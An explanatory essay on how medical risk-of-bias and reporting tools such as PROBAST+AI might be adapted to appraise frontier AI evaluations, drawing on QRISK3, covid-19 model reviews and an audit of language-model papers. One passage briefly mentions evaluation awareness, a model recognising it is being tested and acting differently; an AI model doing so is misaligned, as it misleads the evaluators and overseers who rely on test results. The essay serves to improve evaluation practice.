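# What clinical prediction-model appraisal could teach the reporting of frontier AI evaluations

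## Clinical prediction models, AI evaluations and the tools for appraising studies

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a person has, or will develop, a health outcome. Doctors use these models to decide who should get a scan, a referral or a preventive drug. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than 300 for cardiovascular disease alone. Researchers who reviewed the published studies have mostly found them poorly conducted and poorly reported. Since 2014, medical methodologists have produced written tools that help readers work out what a study did and whether to believe its results.

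Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, also publish performance figures. A regulator or customer reading those figures is in much the same position as a doctor reading about a new risk score. In both cases someone, often the developer, has measured how well a model works, and the reader has to decide how much to trust the result. Whether the medical appraisal tools would help with AI evaluations depends on how the tools work and how similar the two kinds of study are.

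### A heart-risk model from England

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and UK guidelines recommend it. Its authors, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, started with electronic records from 981 general practices in England. These covered 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the outset. The outcome was a first record of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) in GP, hospital or death records. For each sex the researchers fitted a Cox model, a regression in which every risk factor multiplies the rate at which people fall ill. In such a model the predicted risk is

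10-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is the probability that a person with baseline values on every risk factor stays free of the disease for ten years. The x's are the patient's values for age, blood pressure, smoking and so on. Researchers estimate each weight, β, from the data. This step is the model's development, which machine-learning researchers call training.

One sample patient in the paper is a 44-year-old white man who smokes heavily and has migraines. His predicted risk is 9.2% with the risk factors used in the older QRISK2, and 11% when the formula includes migraine and the other new factors. The national guideline set the threshold for high risk at 10%, so the choice of predictors determines whether he is classed as high risk.

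Researchers judge such predictions mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who get the disease above people who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC) or the closely related C statistic. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who gets the disease than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% will get the disease. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, because a model can rank everyone correctly and still predict twice the true risk for each person.

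A model's measured performance also depends on which patients researchers test it on. The easiest choice is the patients whose data they used to build it. Methodologists call the result apparent performance, and it is usually too good because of overfitting, in which a model fitted to a limited set of people picks up accidents of that set along with the real patterns. Collins and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using data on 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly drew subsets of 200 to 10,000 patients and built a model of death in hospital on each, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the patients had a C statistic of 0.815, while apparent performance in the small subsets ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

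Internal validation is meant to correct for this by holding back part of the data or resampling it. The QRISK3 team held back 328 randomly chosen practices with 2.67 million patients. In those practices, the C statistic was 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. The team called the calibration good, and predicted and observed risks were close over most of the range. On average, though, the model underestimated risk, predicting 4.7% for women when the observed risk was 5.8%, and 6.4% for men when it was 7.5%.

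The held-back practices came from the same database as the rest, so this counts as internal validation. Collins and colleagues say bluntly that a random split is not the strength researchers often think it is. It wastes patient data when the dataset is small, and when the dataset is very large there is so little overfitting that testing on the held-back part reveals almost nothing new.

External validation means testing a finished model on data that played no part in building it, typically from another place or period. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) tested QRISK3 on 3.5 million people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The model still ranked people by risk fairly well, with C statistics of 0.83 for women and 0.81 for men, but it was less well calibrated than in England. The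 calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.00 for women in England and 1.68 in the other three nations together; in Wales it was above 2. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together, too low for people at high risk and too high for people at low risk. Gaps in the data may explain some of the difference. Outside England the researchers had only GP records of who fell ill, without hospital and death records, and they had no deprivation scores, so they entered zero for everyone.

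In the same paper, QR4, the successor to QRISK3, has a C statistic of 0.864 among English women aged 18 to 84, but only 0.781 among those aged 40 and over. It is easy to rank a 25-year-old as lower risk than an 80-year-old, so any model looks better when tested on a population with many of both. A performance figure therefore describes a model in a particular population, which is one reason methodologists dislike the phrase "validated model".

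### How developers evaluate frontier AI

An AI evaluation follows the same outline, in that evaluators give a finished model a set of cases and score the results. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, while safety evaluations test whether it could cause, or would engage in, specified harms.

Evaluators begin by choosing or writing tasks, such as multiple-choice questions in graduate chemistry, faults in real software for the model to repair, or requests for help with a crime that a safe model should refuse. They then choose the model version and set the test conditions: the reasoning setting, the prompts, the tools, the software that lets the model act over many steps, and the computing power it may use. Changing any of these conditions can change the same model's score. So can changing elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out the model's best performance. Weak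 elicitation is a particular worry in tests for dangerous skills, because it can produce a falsely reassuring low score.

Scoring is simple when there is an answer key or when a program can check the repaired software. Essays, research plans and long conversations need a judge, who may be a human expert or another AI model following written marking instructions. Evaluators average the marks across tasks, and sometimes across several attempts at each task. The average appears, often next to dozens of other results, in the model report, which the developer publishes with the model (some companies call it a system card or model card). Outside organisations run some evaluations, but in many cases the company that trained the model also chose the tests, ran them and wrote the report.

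Some problems with AI evaluations are familiar to medical researchers. Test material can get into the training data, so that a model recalls answers it should have had to work out. AI researchers call this contamination, and medical researchers call it data leakage. Other problems have no close medical counterpart. QRISK3 predicts heart disease and was checked against recorded cases of it, but an AI test score usually stands in for something broader, such as programming skill or a tendency to deceive. Whether the test measures that broader thing is the question of construct validity. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

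### Extraction form, reporting checklist, risk-of-bias tool

The medical instruments serve different purposes, but people mix them up because they have similar names and Karel Moons and Gary Collins co-wrote all of them.

CHARMS is a form for extracting the same facts from every paper in a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (Moons, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) sets out the form's seven items for framing the review question, including the target population, the time span of the prediction and the moment in care when a doctor would use the model. It also lists eleven domains of facts to collect, from the source of the data to the handling of missing values. The form marks which facts bear on bias, but the completed table does not include a verdict. Reviewers extract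 the facts first and judge the study afterwards, and the template in *CHARMS and PROBAST at your fingertips* follows the same order.

TRIPOD is a checklist of items that a study must disclose, and it is mainly for authors writing up their work. The 2015 version had 22 items, or 37 with sub-items counted separately, as *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* explains. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced it with 27 items and 52 sub-items that cover both regression and machine learning. They write that the new checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to PROBAST for that. A team could test its model only on the patients who supplied the development data, say so, and satisfy the checklist while reporting badly inflated performance.

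PROBAST is a tool that helps readers judge a study's risk of bias, which is the potential for systematic error, in either direction, in a reported performance estimate. Bias differs from imprecision, which comes from small samples and shows up as a wide confidence interval, so even a study of ten million patients can produce a precise estimate that is wrong. Readers also use PROBAST to rate applicability, meaning whether a study's data, conditions and outcome match their intended use. *PROBAST* (Wolff, Moons and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model tested on hospital patients when the reader works in primary care. Hospital patients are typically sicker, so the performance figures may be correct for them but not hold for primary care patients.

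Reporting and bias are separate concerns, but incomplete reporting makes bias harder to assess. An assessor cannot judge details that are missing from a paper, so a study with too little information is rated "unclear".

Methodologists have written many more reporting guides than risk-of-bias tools for clinical studies of AI. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, searched the literature to April 2024 and found 46 instruments for such studies. Of these, 26 were reporting guides and two were risk-of-bias tools. Both risk-of-bias tools were still at the protocol stage, and one was an update of PROBAST.

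### Inside PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the 2019 tool to cover prediction models of any kind, from simple regressions to neural networks. An assessor, such as someone advising general practices in Wales on whether to use QRISK3, works through it in four steps.

The first step is to state the purpose of the assessment: the population, the model and any competing model, the outcome, the timing, the setting and the intended use. For the adviser, that means Welsh adults without heart disease, a ten-year horizon, and a GP deciding about statins. The second step is to classify the study. It may develop a model, evaluate one, or do both, and an evaluation may report apparent performance, internal validation or external validation. The 2017 QRISK3 paper develops the model and validates it internally. For QRISK3, the 2024 paper reports only an evaluation.

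Step three is the bulk of the work. The assessor goes through four domains, answering signalling questions in each.

| Domain | What it covers | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Who is in the data, and where the data came from | 3 | 3 |
| Predictors | Definition and measurement of the model's inputs | 4 | 4 |
| Outcome | Definition and measurement of the predicted event | 4 | 4 |
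| Analysis | Sample size, missing data and other statistical choices | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 16 | 18 |

Signalling questions are worded so that "yes" points to low risk. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and, for some questions, not applicable. Both halves of the tool have the same questions in the first three domains but differ in the analysis domain, where the evaluation half covers topics such as data leakage.

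A "no" points to a possible problem but does not settle the rating. After answering the questions, the assessor rates the whole domain as low, high or unclear and writes down why. With QRISK3, for instance, only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men in the development data had complete records of body mass index, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. QRISK3's developers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, a standard statistical method, and the assessor has to decide whether that was good enough. The first three domains also get an applicability rating, again low, high or unclear, which has no signalling questions. The Welsh adviser might hesitate over that rating, since everyone in the development data lived in England.

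Step four combines the domains into overall ratings, and here too assessors can use their judgement to override the form. Moons and colleagues describe a model that nobody has tested externally, which might be rated high risk for analysis. The assessor may still rate it low risk overall if its developers had a large dataset and did some internal validation, and the other domains are satisfactory. The original QRISK3 study by Hippisley-Cox and colleagues is close to that case.

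With so much discretion, two careful people can rate the same paper differently. Researchers measure agreement between assessors with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### Why model quality and bias are separate ratings

The 2019 tool used a single risk-of-bias rating for two different problems. Wolff and colleagues defined risk of bias as arising when flaws in a study lead to distorted performance estimates "or to an inadequate model to address the research question". The rating therefore could not show whether the assessor was concerned about the performance estimates or the model itself.

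PROBAST+AI has separate ratings for a model's development and its evaluation. Reviewers use 16 questions about development to judge quality, meaning how well the researchers built the model, and 18 questions about evaluation to judge the risk of bias in the performance figures. The reasoning is that bias is a departure from a true value. A finished model has a true performance in a given population, which an estimate can miss, but there is no true value for the process of building a model, so reviewers can only judge how well it was done. Moons and colleagues compare this process to manufacturing a drug or medical device, which happens once, while any number of people can test the product afterwards.

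The two ratings can differ. If a careful external study shows that a crude model built on too few patients predicts poorly, that finding is credible. An excellent model can also be tested so carelessly that its score is uninformative. The distinction suits frontier AI well because one company trains a model and many others may then test it.

### How the questions came about

Experts developed the questions by consensus. For the 2019 version, a steering group of nine surveyed a panel of 40 experts in a seven-round Delphi process, in which participants rate proposals and then see revised ones. They settled on 20 signalling questions.

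For the update, the working group first surveyed more than 50 people who had applied PROBAST to covid-19 models, and used the responses to draw up 26 candidate questions. Three Delphi rounds followed between 2021 and 2023. At least 80% of respondents had to agree on a question for it to be included. In the first round, 95 of 201 invited people completed the survey. In the second, which introduced the split between development and evaluation, 144 of 294 responded to an expanded list of 43 questions. In the third, 131 of 299 responded to a list of 37. In October 2023, a meeting of 26 people discussed ten new or reworded questions. The final tool has 34 questions.

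This is a respectable way to write a standard, and the panels included journal editors, policy makers and people from companies as well as statisticians. But in every round, fewer than half of those invited answered, and recruitment relied partly on personal recommendations. The main limitation is that a vote can show that experts think a question belongs in the tool, but not that studies which fail the question report inflated results. Wolff and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that there was "limited empirical evidence to demonstrate the most important sources of bias".

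### What might carry over

The evaluation half of PROBAST+AI seems to have the most to offer readers of model reports. They seldom learn enough about training to judge how well the developer built the model, and for many purposes they do not need to. It is more pressing for them to know whether the score is biased. Leaked test data or an unrepresentative sample of cases can bias an AI evaluation, just as they can a medical one. The idea of applicability looks useful too, because even a carefully measured score on short coding exercises may be very weak evidence of whether a model can look after a bank's payment system.

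The fit with AI evaluations is looser in other respects. Eleven of the 18 evaluation questions concern participants, predictors and outcomes, but AI evaluations have tasks instead of patients. Test conditions don't correspond well to predictors, because evaluators choose them rather than measure them. Many AI evaluations involve no predicted probabilities, so calibration cannot be assessed. Appraisal would also be laborious, because PROBAST calls for a separate assessment of each model and each relevant outcome, and a single model report may contain dozens of results.

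Medicine has no ready-made alternative either. Only two of the 46 instruments that Cabello and colleagues found deal with chatbots, and neither is a risk-of-bias tool. Anyone who wants to appraise the risk of bias in frontier AI evaluations will have to adapt PROBAST+AI and related tools or write something new. Which parts of the existing tools would catch the flaws that AI evaluations have, and which would only add paperwork?

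## What reviews of clinical prediction models found

Reviewers have used PROBAST to appraise thousands of prediction models, so we have a fair idea of which problems it identifies in practice. The large reviews used the 2019 version, which has a single risk-of-bias rating. They rated most studies at high risk of bias, usually because of the statistical analysis. It is less clear how much readers can learn from that rating when almost every study receives it.

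### The covid-19 living review

Early in 2020, hospitals needed to know which covid-19 patients were likely to deteriorate, and researchers began publishing prediction models within weeks. An international group decided to appraise all of them in a living review, meaning one they keep updating. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered 31 models in 27 papers in its first version. The first update extended the search by two weeks, to 7 April, which raised the total to 66 models in 51 studies.

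The models that predicted the course of the disease had high reported C statistics, from 0.85 to 0.99. The reviewers nevertheless rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias, and two examples show why. One team built a model of severe disease in children using 105 patients, only eight of whom had severe disease, then tested it on the same children and reported a perfect score. Another team tested a system for reading lung scans on Chinese patients with covid-19 and American patients without it, and reported a C statistic of 0.996. A system could do well on that test just by recognising which country a scan came from.

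A third team had records on 1.5 million Americans, but the records included no covid-19 cases, so the team's models predicted hospital admission for pneumonia and similar conditions as a stand-in. This is about the closest parallel in the covid-19 literature to the problem of construct validity in AI evaluation.

The review had grown to 232 models by its third update in January 2021. The BMJ's notice of the update, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis*, described the quality of the models as "gradually improving", but all of them were still at high or unclear risk of bias.

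For the last update of their review, Wynants and colleagues searched up to 17 February 2021. They screened 126,978 titles and included 412 studies, which covered 731 models or validations. Covid-19 tests had become widely available by then, so the group stopped following diagnostic models and concentrated on the 606 models or validations that dealt with prognosis. Of these, 381 were new models and 225 were external validations. The reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

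The count of 29 low ratings gives too favorable a picture, because they came from only five of the 310 papers. Seven were for new models, and the other 22 were all for validations in a single study.

*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 22 published models and tested them on 411 consecutive patients at University College Hospital in London, 115 of whom died. The best models for predicting deterioration reached an AUC of 0.78, while oxygen level on arrival alone reached 0.76. For predicting death in hospital, age alone reached 0.76. The study also weighed correctly flagged patients against false alarms, and on that measure no model was consistently more useful than oxygen level or age alone.

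Most of the low-risk ratings therefore went to one careful test with disappointing results. The test covered only one hospital during the first wave, and some of the models might do better elsewhere. Still, comparing the models with age and oxygen level provides information that a C statistic alone does not, and no PROBAST question requires this comparison.

### What happened with new patients

A high risk of bias means that a model's reported performance may be wrong. To find out, someone has to test the model again, preferably on many people in different places. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) did this for eight models that predict death among hospital patients. The study used individual records for nearly 47,000 patients in 18 countries, calculated each model's performance separately in each hospital, cohort or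 country, and then pooled the results.

The team had planned to use the living review to choose promising models, but at the time every candidate had a high risk of bias in at least one domain. They used a weaker filter instead, excluding models with a high risk of bias in the participants domain, models with poor applicability, and models based on scans.

Four of the eight had a pooled C statistic above 0.70:

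| Model | C statistic in the developers' own data | C statistic in the developers' validation | Pooled C statistic, new patients | Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie model | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

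The four models' ranking by C statistic in the new patients was exactly the reverse of their ranking in the developers' own data. The 4C score, which had the lowest C statistic in the developers' data, was developed with patients from 260 British hospitals, and its performance held up in the new patients. The Wang model's developers built it with data from 296 patients, 19 of whom died, and tested it on another 44.

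Four models are too few to establish a general rule. The team also could not test them all on the same patients, because no dataset recorded every predictor. The 4C score still ranked first in an analysis that allowed for differences between countries. Overfitting is a likely reason for the other three models' decline, though treatment and the mix of patients had also changed.

Calibration was worse than discrimination. Three of the four slopes were well below 1, meaning the predictions were too extreme, the reverse of QRISK3's problem outside England. The Xie model predicted about the right number of deaths on average, but the researchers estimated that actual deaths in a new hospital or country could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four times the predicted number. None of the eight models was well calibrated in every country.

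*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024) could test only four of 144 models from the living review on data from 11,338 patients in nine low- and middle-income countries. It excluded 35 models for a high risk of bias in the participants or predictors domain. Another 94 needed information that was largely missing from the data, such as blood tests or scans. The remaining 11 could not be reconstructed because their papers did not describe them fully and requests for the missing details were unsuccessful.

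All four models had a high risk of bias in the analysis domain, but only two had a lower AUC than their developers had reported. The other two had a higher one. The patients had a median age of 43 and varied widely in age, which may have made them easier to rank by risk. The model with the best AUC, 0.84, also underestimated risk the most, with more than four deaths for every one it predicted.

These results support the reviewers' suspicion of the published figures, but they also show that a reader cannot infer from a rating of "high" how large the error is, or even whether the true figure is lower.

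### Machine learning and liver failure

The problems were much the same before the pandemic, so they can't be explained only by researchers working fast with whatever records they had. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, looked at machine-learning models from all medical specialties, using papers from 2018 and 2019. They screened a random tenth of the 24,814 articles their search returned and found 152 studies that qualified. They excluded studies that used only ordinary regression.

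The 152 studies had produced 1,429 models, far too many to appraise individually, so the reviewers assessed one model per study. They chose the model its authors recommended or, if they recommended none, the one with the best discrimination. Including 19 external validations, the reviewers made 171 assessments and rated 148 (87%) as high risk.

The papers left many of the signalling questions unanswered. Of the 152 studies, 79 did not report whether the people who determined the outcome already knew the patients' predictor values, and 70 gave too little information to judge how the researchers had handled missing data. Only 20 had clearly handled it properly.

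The worst results come from a review of models for acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden and often fatal deterioration in people with liver disease. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, searched the literature to the end of 2025 and found 185 studies that had externally validated 75 models. They assessed each model separately for each patient group and time point, making 1,417 assessments in total. Only seven assessments found a low risk of bias, and in 1,273 (90%) the study had reported nothing about calibration.

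Some of that result comes from how the reviewers applied PROBAST. They put a whole domain at high risk for a single "no" or "probably no", whereas PROBAST allows assessors to decide that a flaw is unimportant. They also rated two-thirds of the assessments as high risk in the participants domain because the studies were retrospective. The 1,417 assessments are not independent, because they come from only 241 groups of patients and a weakness in one group's data counts again for every model tested on it. None of this explains away the missing calibration results, which are a matter of fact rather than judgement.

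Other reviews have been much more favorable. *The Effectiveness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Predicting Healthcare Service Quality Metrics*, a 2026 review that also used PROBAST, rated 33 of 46 studies at low risk of bias. Those studies may have been better, or the assessors may have been more lenient, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

### The recurring flaws

The same flaws come up again and again, and the two broadest reviews counted them in similar ways:

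| Flaw | Covid-19 review, last update (606 models and validations) | Machine-learning review (152 developed models) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration missing or performance poorly assessed | 74% had no calibration plot | 30% used unsuitable measures; 60% gave too little information |
| Too few patients or outcome events | 67% | 56% |
| Missing data mishandled | 48% | 41%; another 46% gave too little information |
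| Overfitting not properly dealt with | 41% | 39% |
| No external validation | Not counted separately; 16% had no validation of any kind | 88% |

Poor calibration reporting was the most common problem in these figures, and the liver-failure review is consistent with this. Small samples were the next most common. In the covid-19 review, the typical new model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. When researchers mishandled missing data, they had usually left out anyone with an incomplete record, which can distort the results if those people differ from the rest.

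The covid-19 column understates how often overfitting was mishandled, because it includes external validations, which test finished models and so offer no chance to mishandle it. If all 250 problem cases were among the 381 new models, about two in three new models had the problem. The column also understates the share of models with no validation, which was a quarter among the new ones.

A lack of external validation is hard to rank. Most of the machine-learning studies left it out, but the omission is more a gap in the evidence than an error in the reported figure. A paper can honestly present an internally validated model and say that it has not yet been tested externally.

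Nearly all of these flaws belong to PROBAST's analysis domain. Wynants and colleagues rated 87% of their entries at high risk of bias in that domain, compared with 18% for participants, 17% for outcomes and 4% for predictors. A quarter of the entries were at low risk in every domain except analysis, which means the researchers collected suitable data but made avoidable statistical mistakes.

These findings don't show that the other domains are mostly fine, because assessors can find only the flaws that a paper reveals. They can count the deaths a paper reports or notice that it has no calibration plot. It is much harder to find out whether somebody knew the outcome when recording a predictor, and about a third of the covid-19 entries were rated "unclear" for predictors. Appraisers of AI evaluations should expect the same imbalance, since they can easily see that a test had only 40 tasks,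 but a model report may contain no sign of contamination.

### Little improvement over time

De Jong, Ramspek and colleagues (2021), in *Appraising prediction research*, examined whether newer studies got better ratings, as they should if researchers had been learning from the guidance. They gathered 50 systematic reviews that had used PROBAST, covering 2,104 models in 1,510 studies. Ratings for each domain were available for only 1,039 of the models, which dated from 1966 to 2020. Of these, 69% were at high risk of bias for analysis, 31% for outcome, 25% for participants and 18% for predictors. Ratings for participants and outcome had improved somewhat over the years, but ratings for analysis had not.

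Two years later, a larger study, *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, 2023), reached much the same conclusion. It collected 139 reviews and compared the ratings over time with how often researchers cited the main methodological papers. The ratings stayed roughly level, and citations did not explain them.

Langenhuijsen and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The simplest is that the guidance had no effect. It may also be too recent for an effect to show. This is certainly a problem for judging PROBAST, which came out in 2019, because the first of these two studies included no models from after 2020. Finally, assessors often disagree about the same study, which could hide real progress.

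The last explanation is a ceiling effect. One high-risk domain is normally enough to make the overall rating high, so a team that fixes three of four serious flaws gets the same rating as a team that fixes none. The covid-19 review provides some direct evidence of this effect, because its reviewers saw quality improving while every model stayed at high or unclear risk.

A ceiling cannot be the full explanation, though, because nearly a third of models were not at high risk for analysis (69% were), and that share had plenty of room to grow. The guidance probably influenced some researchers, but too few of them, or not thoroughly enough, to change the ratings. Anyone tracking the quality of AI evaluations over several years would do better to publish the answers to individual questions, which can show partial progress, than to rely on an overall verdict.

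### How the reviewers managed it

Appraisal on this scale depended on existing infrastructure. Medical papers are indexed in databases such as PubMed and Embase, so reviewers can run a search, state exactly what they searched for and be reasonably sure of finding most of the relevant papers. The covid-19 group also had a continuously updated list of publications about the disease and, from the second update of its review, used a text-analysis tool to help with initial screening.

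Each team of reviewers also worked from a shared form. For the covid-19 review, two people independently extracted the facts from each paper, using a template based on CHARMS and PROBAST. They discussed disagreements, and one of two senior members settled any they couldn't resolve. About 50 people did the extraction. The seven machine-learning reviewers first tested their form on five articles to resolve differences in interpretation. One of them then read every paper, and the other six shared the second reading.

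The covid-19 group also put its results online in CovPrecise's *Living Review*, which lists each model with its outcomes and ratings. A developer who thinks a rating is unfair can see what the group decided. The list also made the later validation studies much easier, since Gupta, Damen and their colleagues could start from an existing catalogue.

Wynants and colleagues could not review every model they came across. Some were used in hospitals but had no scientific publication, and others were online risk calculators whose papers were still under review and unavailable on request. These models may have affected more patients than many of those the review covered.

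Frontier AI developers publish model reports mainly on their own websites, so reviewers would have to compile a list of them themselves. This is manageable because there are far fewer leading AI developers than medical research groups. The common form that reviewers use in medicine may be harder to reproduce. It works because almost every paper has a group of patients, a set of predictors and a defined outcome, and reviewers know to look for all three.

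## Stating what an AI evaluation claims, and about which systems

Before looking for flaws in a study, an appraiser writes down the question the study should answer. This is usually quick for a medical prediction model, because a model such as QRISK3 is a published formula that can stay the same for years. It takes more work for a claim about "AI", because the claim could refer to any of dozens of systems, the developer may have since replaced that system, and the score depends on settings that the claim rarely includes.

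### The six parts of a question

People who use PROBAST+AI start with a template called PICOTS (population, index model, comparator, outcome, timing and setting), in which the index model is the one being appraised. *Prognostic prediction models for pregnancy complications in women with gestational diabetes* explains that PICOTS is a modified form of an older template, PICO, with timing and setting added. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, tells people writing prognosis reviews to state their question in this format.

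The template carries over to AI evaluations fairly well:

| Element | QRISK3 in Wales | An AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults without cardiovascular disease | The tasks of interest, and the people who would bring them to the system |
| Index model | QRISK3 | The exact model version and the test conditions |
| Comparator | QR4, or none | Human experts, another model, or people working without AI |
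| Outcome | First record of heart disease, stroke or transient ischaemic attack | What the evaluators scored |
| Timing | The next ten years, predicted at a consultation | The date of the test, and the stage of the work at which someone would use the system |
| Setting | General practice | Where people would use the system, and under what supervision |

Timing is the hardest element to translate. In medicine it means both the period a prediction covers and the moment when a doctor would use the model. Most AI evaluations involve no forecast, so only the second meaning applies to them. The CHARMS guidance by Moons and colleagues gives the example of predicting pain after hip surgery. If doctors want the prediction before the operation, they can't use a model that needs facts recorded during it. A test of medical diagnosis by an AI model can have the same fault. If the written cases include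 scan results that a doctor would not yet have, the model will look better than it would in a clinic.

Reviewers who use CHARMS record when a study took place, but they do not normally make the date part of the question. For AI, the timing row also has to include the calendar date, because a company can change the model behind a product name at any time.

CHARMS favours outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or pain, over intermediate measures and over process measures such as length of hospital stay. It makes an exception for intermediate measures that have an established causal link to those outcomes, as immune-cell counts do in people with HIV. Most AI test scores are also intermediate measures, so their construct validity matters a great deal.

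Safety claims also need a stated population, index model and comparator. Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses to help with weapons. The relevant population is people trying to get such help, who will rephrase a request after a refusal. A test using one polite request per topic therefore covers a different population. The index model should include the public product's filters. If the concern is how much the model adds to what people can already do, the comparator is the same people using a search engine instead.

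### Rewriting "AI fails at clinical diagnosis"

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an imaginary study that combines common features of recent papers. The study's researchers give medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with no worked examples, reasoning mode, tools or web search. Their methods section omits the model version. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a news headline then reads "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

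An appraiser would try to turn the headline into something like this, where the date, cases and scores are invented for illustration:

> In October 2025, GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) named the correct diagnosis in 54% of 200 written hospital cases. Doctors given the same cases were right in 71%. The model answered each case once, without worked examples, reasoning mode, tools or web search.

The longer claim still gives a clinic good reason to hesitate before buying a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o mini with similar settings. But it does not support several conclusions that a reader might have drawn from the headline.

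The result does not show how GPT-4o mini would do if it could look things up, or how a stronger model would have done, and much stronger ones were available in 2026. The cases were written summaries, so someone had already decided which symptoms were worth mentioning, and a model that must question a patient faces a different task. The doctors competed against the model, so the result is not evidence about doctors who use it. The word "fails" also depends on comparing the model's 54% with the doctors' 71%, since a reader would otherwise have no standard for judging the score.

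Any of these broader conclusions could be true. The best model of 2026 might also do worse than the doctors, but this study is not evidence that it would.

If the paper does not give the version, the appraiser should write "not stated" in that row rather than guess. The appraiser should also fill in the six rows for favorable claims such as "AI outperforms doctors", which become narrower in the same way.

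### The Frontier Lag audit

To find out how common such mismatches are, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. Their search terms included "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". The search returned 112,303 papers, and they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The tasks came from medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and many other fields.

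A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the papers and extracted the details. It worked mainly from titles and abstracts, because readable full texts were available for only 4,766 papers. The two researchers independently labelled a sample to check its work.

They measured each model's strength on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In the four pairs of models that the audit used as a guide, a new generation gained about 12 points on average. For each paper,

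gap = ECI of the strongest publicly available model on the test date − ECI of the model tested

If a paper tested several models, the researchers counted only the strongest. If the paper gave no test date, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

| Finding | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap, with most test dates estimated | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
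| Median gap, stated test dates only | 3.52 points | 746 |
| Abstracts that generalise to "AI" or language models as a class | 52.5% | 18,565 |
| Full texts that give the evaluation date | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Abstracts that say whether reasoning was on or off | 2.2% | 1,044 |
| Full texts that say whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% | 524 |

The last two rows cover only papers whose model had a reasoning mode. The full-text figure is a fairer test than the 2.2% figure for abstracts, because abstracts are short and have to leave things out. Even in the full text, almost four in five of these papers did not mention a setting that can change the score considerably. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts, about 1%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

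The share of abstracts that generalise is an estimate. DeepSeek's model missed about a quarter of the claims that the human coders considered general, so the researchers adjusted its count upwards. The coders' agreed labels for 231 papers gave 53.2%, close to the adjusted figure. The odds of such claims rose by about 23% a year over the period.

The audit found no evidence that researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

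### How large is the gap?

Of the two median gaps in the table, 10.45 points is nearly a whole model generation and 3.52 is less than a third of one. They come from different sets of papers, and authors who report a test date may also choose models more carefully. The median gap also depends heavily on the assumed dates. It is 3.83 points if testing took place a year before publication and 14.84 if it took place on the day of publication.

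The audit also assumed that papers naming only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. This affects 1,897 of the 12,668 papers. The full text named the model in 189 of them. The assumed model was further behind the frontier than the real one in 119 cases and level with it in the other 70, so every error made the gap look larger. When the researchers instead assumed that authors had used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, the median fell to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous, since many people used the free version.

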